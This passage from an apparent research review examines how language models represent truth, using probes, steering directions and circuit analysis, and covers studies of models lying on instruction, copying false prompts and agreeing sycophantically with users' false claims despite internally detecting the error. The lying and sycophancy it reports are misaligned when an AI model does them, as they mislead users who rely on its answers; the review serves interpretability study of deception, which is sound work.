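The ranges cover four agents, from mostly untruthful to mostly truthful. The probes recovered both answers well for all four, so Joshi and colleagues conclude that the network computes both answers and then outputs the one that fits the agent.

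The design may partly explain this result. No agent was perfectly consistent, so the network had to give the true answer some probability to predict even an untruthful agent well. It might compute only the false answer for an agent who never told the truth. The weights must contain the false rule in some form, but the probes can't show whether it shares weights with the true rule. Finding out would require a deletion test like the one Doshi and colleagues ran on random errors.

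### Truth signals in pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for signs of the same behaviour in Llama-3-8B, a model that Meta trained on ordinary text. They had it complete sentences about the language someone speaks. The model gave the correct answer a 4.55 times lower probability after two false sentences than after true ones. The co-occurrence hypothesis predicts a fall like this, though the model might also have used the false sentences as examples of the kind of answer to give.

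A linear probe on Llama's middle and later layers separated true sentences from false ones with more than 95% accuracy. To test whether this separation affected the output, the researchers subtracted the average activation for false sentences from the average for true ones, multiplied the result by 3 and added it to the activations in layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. Moving activations along this truth direction can therefore change Llama's answers, but the test doesn't show that Llama computes the direction by subtraction and normalisation.

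Some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model's weights from different points in training, which let researchers see when a truth signal appears. Ravfogel and colleagues tested checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B on groups of CounterFact statements in which the earlier statements were either all true or all false. They measured how often the model completed the last statement correctly, how much more uncertain it was after false statements, and how well a probe could identify whether the earlier statements were true or false. The probe's score, AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

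| Training step | Correct completions, % | Extra uncertainty after false context (entropy) | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2 | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7 | 0.286 | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 72.7 | 0.329 | 0.76 |
| 80,000 | 82.2 | 0.419 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5 | 0.518 | 0.83 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see some resemblance to the two phases here, since the uncertainty gap keeps growing after memorisation slows down. But the phases overlap heavily. By step 3,000, when the model completed only a quarter of the statements correctly, it was already less certain after false statements than after true ones. The researchers suggest that the phases overlap because a large model is exposed to new facts throughout training. The phases could then overlap in the averages even if the model memorised each fact before it could detect errors about it.

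Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates the signal in Pythia, where it builds up gradually over many layers. This is evidence against large models using the small network's exact mechanism, though they could still compare stored and stated answers in some other way. The researchers describe their mechanism as one possibility and probably not the only one.

Studies of other models also find that the signal appears early, but their results differ on how much it improves later. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, trained probes on TruthfulQA at 360 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model from LLM360, an open-model project. Probe accuracy rose at the start of training and then fluctuated. They also took a truth direction from a checkpoint halfway through training and added it to the activations of the finished chat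 model. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 73%, compared with 70% for a direction from the chat model itself. A direction that forms by the midpoint can evidently still work after the rest of training and fine-tuning, although they tested only one such checkpoint.

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) found longer-lasting improvement in the OLMo-3 models. They trained probes on up to a million statements, in pairs that differ only in the answer. In one pair, Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army according to one statement and in the Marine Corps according to the other. Wu and Wei report probe error, which is 1 minus AUC, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0.

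| Point in training | Probe error, OLMo-3 7B | Probe error, OLMo-3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 steps (7B) or 15,000 steps (32B) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of the first stage | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| End of the second stage | 0.105 | – |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |

The smaller model made more than half of its total improvement over guessing in the first 10,000 steps, but its error then fell by about another 60%. Qian and colleagues may have missed gains like these because TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, which makes small changes hard to detect.

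The later gains may come from the model learning more facts rather than from a clearer truth signal. A model can't detect the error about Bruce Darnell until it has stored which service he joined, so probe error falls as it learns, even if its way of checking facts stays the same. Comparisons between models of different sizes have the same problem. Wu and Wei found that error in the Qwen2.5 family fell from 0.18 with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 with 72 billion, but larger models also tend to know more facts. To separate the two effects, researchers could test each checkpoint only on facts it already completes correctly.

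## Whether true and false lie on one axis in trained language models

The probes in the Pythia and OLMo-3 experiments used a single direction, with true statements towards one end and false ones towards the other. Other studies have found that one direction is often not enough, and some researchers conclude that language models do not encode truth and falsehood as opposites. The extra directions do exist, but the best-documented ones have simple explanations, such as negation and unfamiliar names, that require only one store of facts.

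### Probes that failed on negated statements

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues found a truth direction without labelling any statement as true or false. Their method takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values, such as a claim and its negation, and searches for a direction that separates the two statements in each pair. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network on labelled activations to classify statements as true or false. Its accuracy suggested that models represent whether a statement is true.

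Azaria and Mitchell had trained their classifier only on affirmative statements, such as "Galileo Galilei lived in Italy". When Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on negated versions, it failed. They concluded that it had learned some feature that accompanied truth in its training data but not elsewhere. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then found that a linear probe trained on affirmative and negated statements about one topic also worked on other topics, but a probe trained only on affirmative statements still failed on negated ones. These results did not settle whether models have one general truth direction or a narrower one for each type of statement.

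### Truth and matching

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that the failures come from a second direction. They gave Llama-3-8B true and false statements on six topics, including the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements, along with a negated version of each. They recorded the activations at the final token in layer 12 and approximated each one as

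$$\hat{a} = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation for statements with the same topic and polarity. The truth value $\tau$ is $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and the polarity $p$ is $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones.

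| Statement | $\tau$ | $p$ | $\tau p$ | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | $\mu + t_G + t_P$ |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 | $\mu - t_G - t_P$ |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 | $\mu + t_G - t_P$ |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 | $\mu - t_G + t_P$ |

The difference between true and false is $2(t_G + t_P)$ for the affirmative statements and $2(t_G - t_P)$ for the negated ones. The dot product of these two differences is

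$$4\left(\lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2\right)$$

which is zero when $t_G$ and $t_P$ are equally long. In the simplest case, $t_G$ and $t_P$ are also perpendicular, with $t_G = (1, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, 1)$. A probe trained on affirmative statements then points along $(1, 1)$. Leaving out $\mu$, it gives "Paris is in France" a score of 2 and "Paris is in Japan" a score of −2, but it gives both negated statements 0 and so can't tell them apart.

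If $t_P$ is 1.5 times as long as $t_G$, the probe points along $(1, 1.5)$. It then gives the true negated statement −1.25 and the false one +1.25, which is the wrong way round. As long as $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular, the cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions is

$$\frac{\lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2}{\lVert t_G \rVert^2 + \lVert t_P \rVert^2}$$

so a probe's behaviour on negations depends on which direction is longer.

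In Llama-3-8B, $t_G$ separated true from false statements of both polarities with an AUC of 0.98. When Bürger and colleagues held out one topic at a time, $t_G$ still worked almost perfectly on the held-out topic. $t_P$ had an AUC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones, so it ranked nearly every false negated statement above the true ones.

Bürger and colleagues also averaged the activations for true and for false statements on each topic, then looked for the directions along which these averages varied most. Two directions accounted for more than 60% of the variation and closely matched $t_G$ and $t_P$, with cosines of 0.98 and 0.97. Because this method always returns perpendicular directions, $t_G$ and $t_P$ must be within about 26 degrees of perpendicular. The researchers did not find a third major direction when they added German translations and sentences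 joined by "and" or "or". They found a similar two-dimensional pattern in Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral models.

The paper claims only that truth takes up at least two dimensions. With $t_G$ and $t_P$ removed from the activations, a probe could still separate true statements about cities from false ones, but it failed on other topics. The model therefore also has features that correlate with truth within a single topic.

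The two directions need not involve separate knowledge of truths and falsehoods. The product $\tau p$ is $+1$ whenever the sentence names a city with its own country, whether or not it contains "not". On this reading, $t_P$ carries the result of comparing the two names, much like the mismatch signal that Ravfogel and colleagues found in their small transformer. The network can combine that result with the polarity to work out whether the statement is true, which it is if the names match and there is no "not", or if they don't match and there is one. For this, the network needs one stored link from Paris to France and some way of handling negation. It needs a further nonlinear step after the comparison because no weighted sum of the match and the polarity gives the right answer in all four cases.

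### How the two directions change with depth

If models compare the names before they apply the negation, $t_P$ should be stronger in early layers and $t_G$ in later ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations and $t_G$ for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, $t_G$ accounted for more than $t_P$, whose share was falling.

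Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on affirmative city statements. In layers 4 to 10, it separated true affirmative statements from false ones almost perfectly but had an AUC near 0 on negated statements, which means it ranked them in reverse. The formula above predicts this kind of reversal, since the variation at layer 7 implies a cosine of about −0.58 between the affirmative and negated truth directions. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe began to work on both. A single axis is therefore a good approximation for simple facts in the later layers of this model.

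Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern is a transitional stage, and that early probes mostly capture surface features such as polarity. But polarity alone can't explain how the early probe separated true affirmative statements from false ones, because they all have the same polarity. The probe must have detected something about whether the city and country go together. Early layers might retrieve the country, or they might register only that the two names often appear near each other in text.

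Evidence from a smaller model suggests that the depth at which $t_G$ becomes stronger than $t_P$ varies between models. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a single-author preprint, compared affirmative and negated statements halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B. The cosine between their truth directions was −0.415, which would follow if $t_P$ were about 1.6 times as long as $t_G$. The affirmative direction had an AUC of 0.981 on affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction reached 0.954 on negated statements. In Llama-3.1-8B, $t_G$ was already stronger by the halfway point.

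### Statements that are neither true nor false

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reject the single axis for a different reason. A model may have no information about a claim, and a probe with only two classes has no label for such a claim. They tested 16 open models, each with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, on three datasets covering city locations, medical uses of drugs and word meanings. Each dataset contained true statements, false statements and statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". No model could have learned whether the statements with invented names were true, so the researchers labelled them "neither".

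Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad first let ordinary two-class probes return "neither" when the score did not clearly favour true or false. These probes often classed the invented statements as confidently true or false. They then trained three probes for each model and dataset, each separating one class from the other two. They used both a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on the final token only, and their own method, sAwMIL, which uses every token and learns which ones carry the signal. The sAwMIL probes transferred best to other datasets.

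If true and false were exact opposites, the "is true" and "is false" directions would have a cosine of −1. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad plot cosines that are less negative, and sAwMIL's are the furthest from −1. They also report each pair's effective rank, which is 1 if the two directions lie on the same line and 2 if they are perpendicular and equally long. It averaged 1.73 for the support vector machine and 1.93 for sAwMIL. They conclude that models encode true and false as "related rather than polar concepts".

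The angles alone don't support this conclusion, for a geometrical reason that does not come from the paper. Suppose that the average activations for true and false statements are two units apart, and that the average for "neither" lies at a distance $h$ from their midpoint, at right angles to the line between them. Suppose also that each probe points from the average of the other two classes to the average of its own. The coordinates are then true $(1, 0)$, false $(-1, 0)$ and neither $(0, h)$, and the probe directions are

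$$\text{is true: } \left(\tfrac{3}{2}, -\tfrac{h}{2}\right) \qquad \text{is false: } \left(-\tfrac{3}{2}, -\tfrac{h}{2}\right)$$

Both directions point partly away from "neither", because each probe has to exclude it. Their cosine is $(h^2 - 9)/(h^2 + 9)$.

| Position of "neither" | $h$ | Cosine between "is true" and "is false" |
|---|---|---|
| Midway between true and false | 0 | −1 |
| Slightly off the line | 1 | −0.8 |
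| Third corner of an equilateral triangle | 1.73 | −0.5 |
| Further away | 3 | 0 |

In every row, true and false are the two ends of one line, and only the position of "neither" changes. The arrangement doesn't have to be symmetrical. If "neither" lies directly above "true" at a height of 1.73, the cosine is −0.43. A two-class probe would then score the invented statements the same as true ones, which could also explain why those probes were wrong with high confidence.

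The reported effective ranks are consistent with this explanation. Under a common definition based on the entropy of the singular values, two equally long directions with a cosine of −0.5 have an effective rank of 1.93, the same as the average for sAwMIL. A third class about as far from true and false as they are from each other would be enough to produce this figure. The match may be a coincidence, because the average covers many models and datasets, and other definitions of effective rank would imply a different cosine.

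The sAwMIL method may also push the two directions closer together. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", it treats "Latvia" as the part that can carry a truth value and labels the earlier words as negative examples. Both the "is true" and "is false" probes therefore have to separate the end of a claim from its beginning, so their directions may share a component unrelated to truth. The support vector machine avoids this problem by using only the final token, and its directions were closer to opposite.

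The experiment provides good evidence for a third kind of state, but a single fact store could produce such a state whenever a lookup finds nothing. The "neither" signal might also partly reflect the unusual spelling of invented names such as "Staakess". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that these names may not represent ordinary gaps in a model's knowledge, and suggest testing real facts that postdate the model's training.

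They also tested whether the directions affect a model's output. They gave each model the start of a statement, such as "The city of Riga is in", and shifted the activation at the last token forwards or backwards along a direction. They then took the difference between the resulting change in the log-probability of the correct ending and the change for a random ending of the same length, which removes any effect the shift has on all words alike. At the strongest setting, the remaining effect, measured in standard deviations of the leftover variation, was 0.439 for sAwMIL's "is true" direction, 0.411 for the general truth direction of Bürger and colleagues, and 0.155 for the difference between the average true and false activations.

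These directions therefore influence which answer the model gives, and do so before the text contains a claim to check. But Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used only the "is true" directions from their multiclass probes. To find out whether falsehood has a separate influence, they would also need to shift the activations along the part of the "is false" direction that does not overlap with "is true".

### Counting the directions that change an answer

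Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, searched for as many directions as possible that could change a model's judgement of a statement. They told five models to answer "Yes" if a statement was correct and "No" if it was not. Each direction had to change the answer from "No" to "Yes" for a false statement when added to the activations, and from "Yes" to "No" for a true statement when removed. The search also penalised directions that changed the model's responses to ordinary instructions.

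A set of perpendicular directions $v_1, \ldots, v_k$ defines a cone, which contains every combination

$$\lambda_1 v_1 + \lambda_2 v_2 + \cdots + \lambda_k v_k$$

in which no $\lambda_i$ is negative and at least one is positive. If the whole cone affects the model's judgement, a random combination should work as well as the directions that the search found. Yu and colleagues tested 64 random combinations for each cone and recorded the percentage of answers that changed.

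| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

In the larger models, cones with up to five dimensions changed nearly every answer. Yu and colleagues conclude that a single direction captures only part of how these models represent truth. They did not find a similar cone for sentiment, so the method doesn't work for every concept.

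However, a direction that only made the model more likely to say "Yes" would also pass both tests. Removing the cones' directions barely affected responses to 200 ordinary instructions, but these involved tasks such as summarising and rewriting, which rarely call for a yes or no. When the models could answer freely, some responded with "Sí" or "Nein", so the directions are not tied to particular English words, but they could still represent agreement and disagreement. Asking "Is this statement false?" would help distinguish the two explanations, because a truth direction should then push the answer towards "No".

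The additional directions also had almost no overlap with the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines were around $10^{-9}$. Two random directions in that model's 3,584-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about ±0.017, so values this close to zero suggest that the search procedure forced the directions to be perpendicular. If so, the near-zero overlap is not a finding about the model.

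Yu and colleagues counted the directions that can change a model's output, while Bürger and colleagues counted the directions along which true and false statements differ on average. A model could represent truth along one direction and still have many others that affect its answers at a later stage.

### Different subjects, tasks and prompts

Truth directions also vary with the kind of fact. Vicidomini took pairs of affirmative statements that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and subtracted one statement's activation from the other's. Vicidomini then used the direction along which these differences were largest as a single truth axis, and compared it with an ordinary linear probe trained on the full activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

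| Statements | AUC of the axis | AUC of the probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact prompts, and Vicidomini argues that truth takes up more dimensions when a model has learned fewer facts. But an ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, since it computes one weighted sum of the activations. The gap shows that the direction with the largest differences is not the one that best separates true from false, which can happen even if one direction is enough to separate them.

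Results from 14 small models only partly support the claim about knowledge. Vicidomini reports that within each family of models, the gap narrows as the share of known facts rises. The two base Llama 3.2 models fit this pattern, and the Qwen models mostly do. But in the two Granite models, the gap widened slightly, from 0.144 to 0.150, as the share of known facts rose from 26% to 34%. The two Gemma models also go against the pattern.

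Vicidomini's more informative comparison, across subjects, used a separate truth axis for each of 33 kinds of fact, such as a person's native language or a product's manufacturer. The angles between these axes were similar across the 14 models, with an average correlation between models of 0.80 after adjusting for measurement noise. This agrees with the topic-specific features that Bürger and colleagues found, and the mismatch mechanism could produce both results. In Ravfogel and colleagues' network, comparing Rome with Paris leaves a remainder made up of the vectors for those names. A mismatch between two languages would leave a different remainder, even if the same procedure produced both.

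Poulis and colleagues studied statements that require more than one simple lookup. Probes for city locations, negations and pairs of facts joined by "and" reached near-perfect scores in the early to middle layers, but probes for arithmetic needed later layers. Some counting tasks were much harder, such as judging whether exactly two of five listed cities were in Germany. A probe trained on that task reached an AUC of only about 0.82, and a probe trained on a similar two-city task scored 0.57 on the five-city version, close to chance.

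A model can solve the two-city task without counting, by checking whether both cities are in the named country. The drop appeared as soon as the list had three cities. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer these questions correctly, so the low scores may reflect poor counting as well as weak truth directions. But the directions did not depend entirely on the task. A probe trained on single-operation sums, such as "37 + 15 = 52", reached an average AUC of 0.96 on the three simpler factual tasks.

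The prompt also changed the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it, the direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the one for the statement alone. Much of this change seems to depend on the "Answer:" cue. The direction stayed close to the original when they kept the question but left out "Answer:". It moved substantially, though less than with the real question, when they kept "Answer:" and replaced the question with the meaningless phrase "Green table running bright".

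Asking a real question did improve transfer between tasks. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to the simpler factual tasks when prompts contained only statements, but reached an average AUC of 0.96 across prompts that asked for a judgement. The meaningless phrase brought no such improvement. The model may be more likely to represent correctness in a form that different tasks share when it is asked to judge a statement.

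### What a probe can establish

If a probe works on new topics and on both polarities, then a weighted sum of the activations can extract information about truth. Bürger and colleagues tested this in a harder setting, using lies that Llama-3-8B produced during role-play. In one scenario, the model played an estate agent who badly needed to sell a property with hidden termites, and a buyer asked about bugs. A classifier based on $t_G$ and trained only on simple statements separated 49 clear lies from 55 clearly truthful replies with 94% accuracy. Ordinary logistic regression reached 79%, although the two methods had done about equally well on new topics. The prompt supplied the relevant fact in the termite scenario, so the signal is not limited to facts stored in the model's weights.

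Searching for the best layer can also produce good scores by chance. Vicidomini repeated the full search after randomly swapping the labels within each of the 45 pairs of common facts. The best layer still averaged an AUC of 0.588, and 5% of the runs exceeded 0.664. The score with the original labels, 0.938, is far above that range, but a score of 0.65 from a search on so few pairs would be weak evidence.

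Ending statements with a full stop can affect the measured truth axis. If a statement ends with "planet", the final token's activation contains information about that word as well as any judgement of the claim. Adding a full stop gives both statements in a pair the same final token. In Vicidomini's experiments, this change rotated the truth axis by more than 60 degrees. Without the full stop, the average gap between the axis and the full probe fell from 0.094 to 0.016, so truth appeared more one-dimensional.

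A probe can score low even when the model has the knowledge, because the signal may be at another token or layer, or in a form that no weighted sum can extract. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that probes built for the last token became much less reliable when they were applied to every word in a sentence. Some gave high-confidence predictions for words such as "the" and "city", before the statement had made any claim.

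In all these studies, the probes measured the truth of claims that were already in the text, including the estate agent's lie about termites. The results are therefore about how models detect false claims, not how they produce them.

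## What happens inside a model that outputs a falsehood

A model that names Melbourne as Australia's capital might have retrieved "Canberra" and then replaced it. It might also have followed a stored link from Australia to Melbourne, or copied the word from earlier in the prompt. Researchers use three methods to tell these apart. The logit lens applies the network's final readout to the residual stream at an earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of what the network would predict if it stopped there. In ablation, researchers switch off a component, usually by setting its output to zero, and see how the answer changes. In activation patching, they run the network on two prompts and copy some activations from one run into the other to find which components account for the difference in output.

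### Copying a falsehood from the prompt

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 models up to 40 worked examples of tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, followed by a new case. The false examples had consistently swapped labels, so every positive sentence was labelled "negative". These examples reduced the average accuracy of one model, GPT-J, from 66% to 37% across 14 datasets.

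Measured with the logit lens, accuracy in the early layers was similar whether the examples were right or wrong. Accuracy after right and wrong examples then diverged sharply, between layers 13 and 14 of GPT-J for most datasets, and accuracy after wrong examples fell in later layers. When Halawi and colleagues removed the late layers, or only the attention or feed-forward steps in them, accuracy after wrong examples changed as follows.

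| Model | Whole model, % | Without late layers, % | Without late attention, % | Without late feed-forward steps, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |

The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so the improvement is clear in GPT-J, weaker in GPT2-XL and undetectable in GPT-NeoX. Even in GPT-J, removing the late layers closed only 12 points of the 28-point gap between correct and false examples. The false examples had already affected many predictions before those layers, so late overriding explains only part of the gap.

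An attention step contains several heads, which copy information from different earlier tokens in parallel. Halawi and colleagues found heads in GPT-J that attended to the labels of similar earlier examples and made the model more likely to output those labels. Zeroing five of these heads reduced the accuracy gap by 39% on average. Similar copying may partly explain why false sentences lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy in the experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues.

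In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied a more direct conflict, using prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 Small scored "Google" above "Apple" in 96% of cases like this. The scores for both words rose through the network, and the false word's score was higher after the fifth layer. This looks more like competition between two answers than like the network first settling on the true answer and then discarding it.

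Some late attention heads copied the false word, and two others suppressed it but did little to promote "Apple" directly. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the two suppressing heads' attention to the false word by five, the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%. When they removed both heads, it fell to 0.65%.

In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) confirmed the main results in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-6.9B but found several problems. Without the false statement, GPT-2 Small had given the true answer for only 5,179 of the 10,000 original prompts. Many product names also contained the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". On a filtered set of prompts, turning the second sentence into a question raised the share of true answers to about 50%, which means much of the original effect came from repeating a sentence word for word.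 In Llama 3.1 8B, adjusting the most influential heads raised the share only from 15% to 22%. Either newer models spread this function over more heads, or the logit lens fails to find the right ones.

In these experiments, the false answer was already in the prompt, so the network could produce it without having stored it in the weights.

### Lying on instruction

When researchers tell a model to lie, the prompt usually contains no false answer to copy. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) asked LLaMA-2-70b-chat whether simple statements were true, and instructed it either to be honest or to lie. With the best prompts, it answered more than 95% of questions correctly when told to be honest and often less than 5% when told to lie. In the early and middle layers, some probes trained on honest runs were about 90% accurate on lying runs. After about layer 23, the accuracy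 of many probes fell to as low as 10%, which means they labelled most true statements false and most false statements true.

Campbell and colleagues then copied attention outputs in layers 19 to 23 from honest runs into lying runs. Accuracy on scientific facts rose from 2% to 63%. Copying the outputs of only 46 attention heads, or 0.9% of the total, raised it to 83%. On five other topics, the same heads brought accuracy to between 40% and 72%, compared with 65% to 98% in honest runs.

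This patch might correct the lie even if the 46 heads do nothing specific to lying, because activations from an honest run may already contain the correct answer. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, largely avoided this problem by copying average activations from lying runs into honest runs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An average over many statements can carry the instruction to lie, but not whether a particular statement is true. Patching a handful of heads in the middle layers produced most of the change in the answers, while patching the same number of random heads had almost no effect.

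Yang and colleagues also measured the truth direction at each layer, as the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. From the early to the late layers, the directions for honest and lying runs went from nearly parallel to perpendicular to almost opposite. The pattern held across many of the 156 instructions to lie, and when the researchers told the model to agree with a user's wrong opinion.

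The paper describes this as rotation, but the same measurements could come from two fixed directions. Let $\tau$ again be the truth value ($\pm 1$), and let $s$ be $+1$ for an instruction to be honest and $-1$ for an instruction to lie. The model should answer "True" when $\tau s = +1$. Suppose a layer represents the truth value $\tau$ along one direction with strength $a$, and the planned answer $\tau s$ along a perpendicular direction with strength $b$. The measured truth direction is then $(a, b)$ in honest runs and $(a, -b)$ in lying runs, and the cosine between them is

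$$\frac{a^2 - b^2}{a^2 + b^2}$$

This falls from 1 to −1 as the first signal weakens and the second strengthens, even though neither direction changes. The formula has the same form as the one for affirmative and negated statements, with the instruction to lie replacing "not".

Unlike a true-false question, an open question has many possible false answers. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie about facts such as the capital of Australia. At the question mark, the logit lens gave "Canberra" in the late layers. A few tokens later, within the fixed formatting markers that precede every reply, it gave "New York", "Sydney" and "Perth", and the model then answered "Melbourne".

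Huan and colleagues zeroed the feed-forward steps at these markers, five layers at a time. Doing this anywhere in roughly the first 15 layers made the model worse at lying, and it often told the truth instead. The same intervention had little effect when the model was answering truthfully. Further tests suggested that the model gathers information at the markers about the subject of the question around layer 10, and about the words that call for a lie around layers 11 and 12. The result then reaches the last token around layer 13. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved similarly, at somewhat later layers.

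The researchers conclude that the model uses the markers as a scratchpad specifically for lying. However, the truthful prompts were plain questions, while the lying prompts added an instruction that changed the answer. The model might use the markers similarly when following a harmless instruction, such as giving only the first letter of the capital.

The network can also output "Melbourne" without having stored Melbourne as the capital, because it can use the true fact that Melbourne is a large Australian city. This complicates the deletion test for separate stores, since the lie could survive the loss of the link from Australia to Canberra even if the network had never stored a false capital.

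### Sometimes the truth needs the extra components

Removing a few heads made the models in two of these studies more accurate, but it can also make a model less accurate. In the single-author preprint *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) studied sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false claim. Pandey ranked attention heads twice, first by how much their output changed between true and false statements, then by how much it changed between prompts with correct and incorrect user opinions. Across 12 models, 40% to 87% of the top heads appeared in both rankings. When Pandey silenced the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, the rate at which it agreed with false claims rose from 28% to 81%.

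| Source of the false answer | Heads removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to lie | 12 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Lies fall to about the model's ordinary error rate |
| False examples | 5 in GPT-J | The accuracy gap shrinks by 39% |
| A false statement to repeat | 2 in GPT-2 Small | True answers fall from 4.13% to 0.65% |
| A user's false opinion | The shared heads in Gemma-2-2B | Agreement rises from 28% to 81% |

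In the last two rows, the model needed particular heads to answer correctly despite a falsehood in the prompt. A false answer can therefore depend on fewer specialised components than a true one.

Pandey interprets the result as evidence that the models detect the user's error but agree anyway. In Gemma-2-2B, silencing the heads barely changed accuracy on isolated claims, which went from 69% to 70%, so the heads seem to affect agreement more than knowledge. The same comparison is less informative in Qwen3-8B, where accuracy was 50% both before and after, the rate expected from guessing on true-false questions. In the 70-billion-parameter models, silencing the shared heads no longer had a reliable effect, and Pandey suggests that other components can perform the same function.

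Pandey also ranked the heads for instructed lying in seven models. Between 25% and 74% of the top heads were also top heads for sycophancy. This overlap is hard to reconcile with a circuit used only for lying, though some individual heads could still be used only for that.

### Common knowledge first, the speaker second

One view is that a model first retrieves common knowledge and then adjusts it for the speaker or the story. Representing a separate set of facts for every author would be wasteful, since even fantasy novels usually change only a few things. People in them still get hungry, and stones still fall. If this view is right, the early layers should compute much the same thing for every speaker, and the differences should appear in later layers.

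The lying experiments fit this order, but true-false questions make it almost unavoidable. A model must use information about which answer is right to give the wrong one 95% of the time. Open questions are better evidence because a model could lie about Australia's capital by naming nearly any other city. In Huan and colleagues' example, "Canberra" still appeared first.

The adjustment can also begin early. Campbell and colleagues located the switch about a quarter of the way through LLaMA-2-70b-chat. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the lying and honest runs began to separate at around layer 9 of 32. The logit lens is a poor guide to exactly when retrieval happens. Dotsinski and colleagues found that it showed almost nothing about either answer in the first 15 layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

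A genuine mistake is a harder case for this view because the network may have no true answer to adjust. Yang and colleagues asked a model each question ten times and compared the questions it got right at least eight times with those it got wrong at least eight times. For the second group, true and false statements were harder to separate, and their representations in the late layers formed curves rather than a straight line. The network had no stable truth direction to reverse for these questions. This is largely expected, because the statements were labeled using facts that the model had failed to report.

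The second group probably mixes errors from guessing with errors from stored misconceptions. A model guessing at random on a true-false question would have about a 5% chance of being wrong at least eight times out of ten, while a model that had stored a misconception would be wrong nearly every time. Only the guessing errors reflect a gap in the model's knowledge, and the experiment doesn't separate them from the misconceptions.

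If a misconception is common enough to be worth storing, the network could retrieve it as directly as it retrieves the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The training text may also contain corrections, and the network could then store both answers. That would be a small separate store of the kind this view leaves out.

The circuit studies did not test misconceptions directly. Huan and colleagues found that removing the heads that mattered most for lying reduced false answers to the ordinary error rate but did not eliminate them, which suggests that some errors may not depend on those heads. However, the researchers had chosen questions that the model rarely got wrong, so there were few errors to examine. A better test would compare the layers at which the model's answers appear for common myths and equally common facts, and check whether it still repeats the myths after those heads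 are removed.

With fiction, the network often has no true answer to override. No fact about the real London determines where Sherlock Holmes lives, so the network has to retrieve Baker Street from a stored link to Holmes. It can still use its ordinary knowledge of London for the rest of the story.

### When outputs and probes disagree

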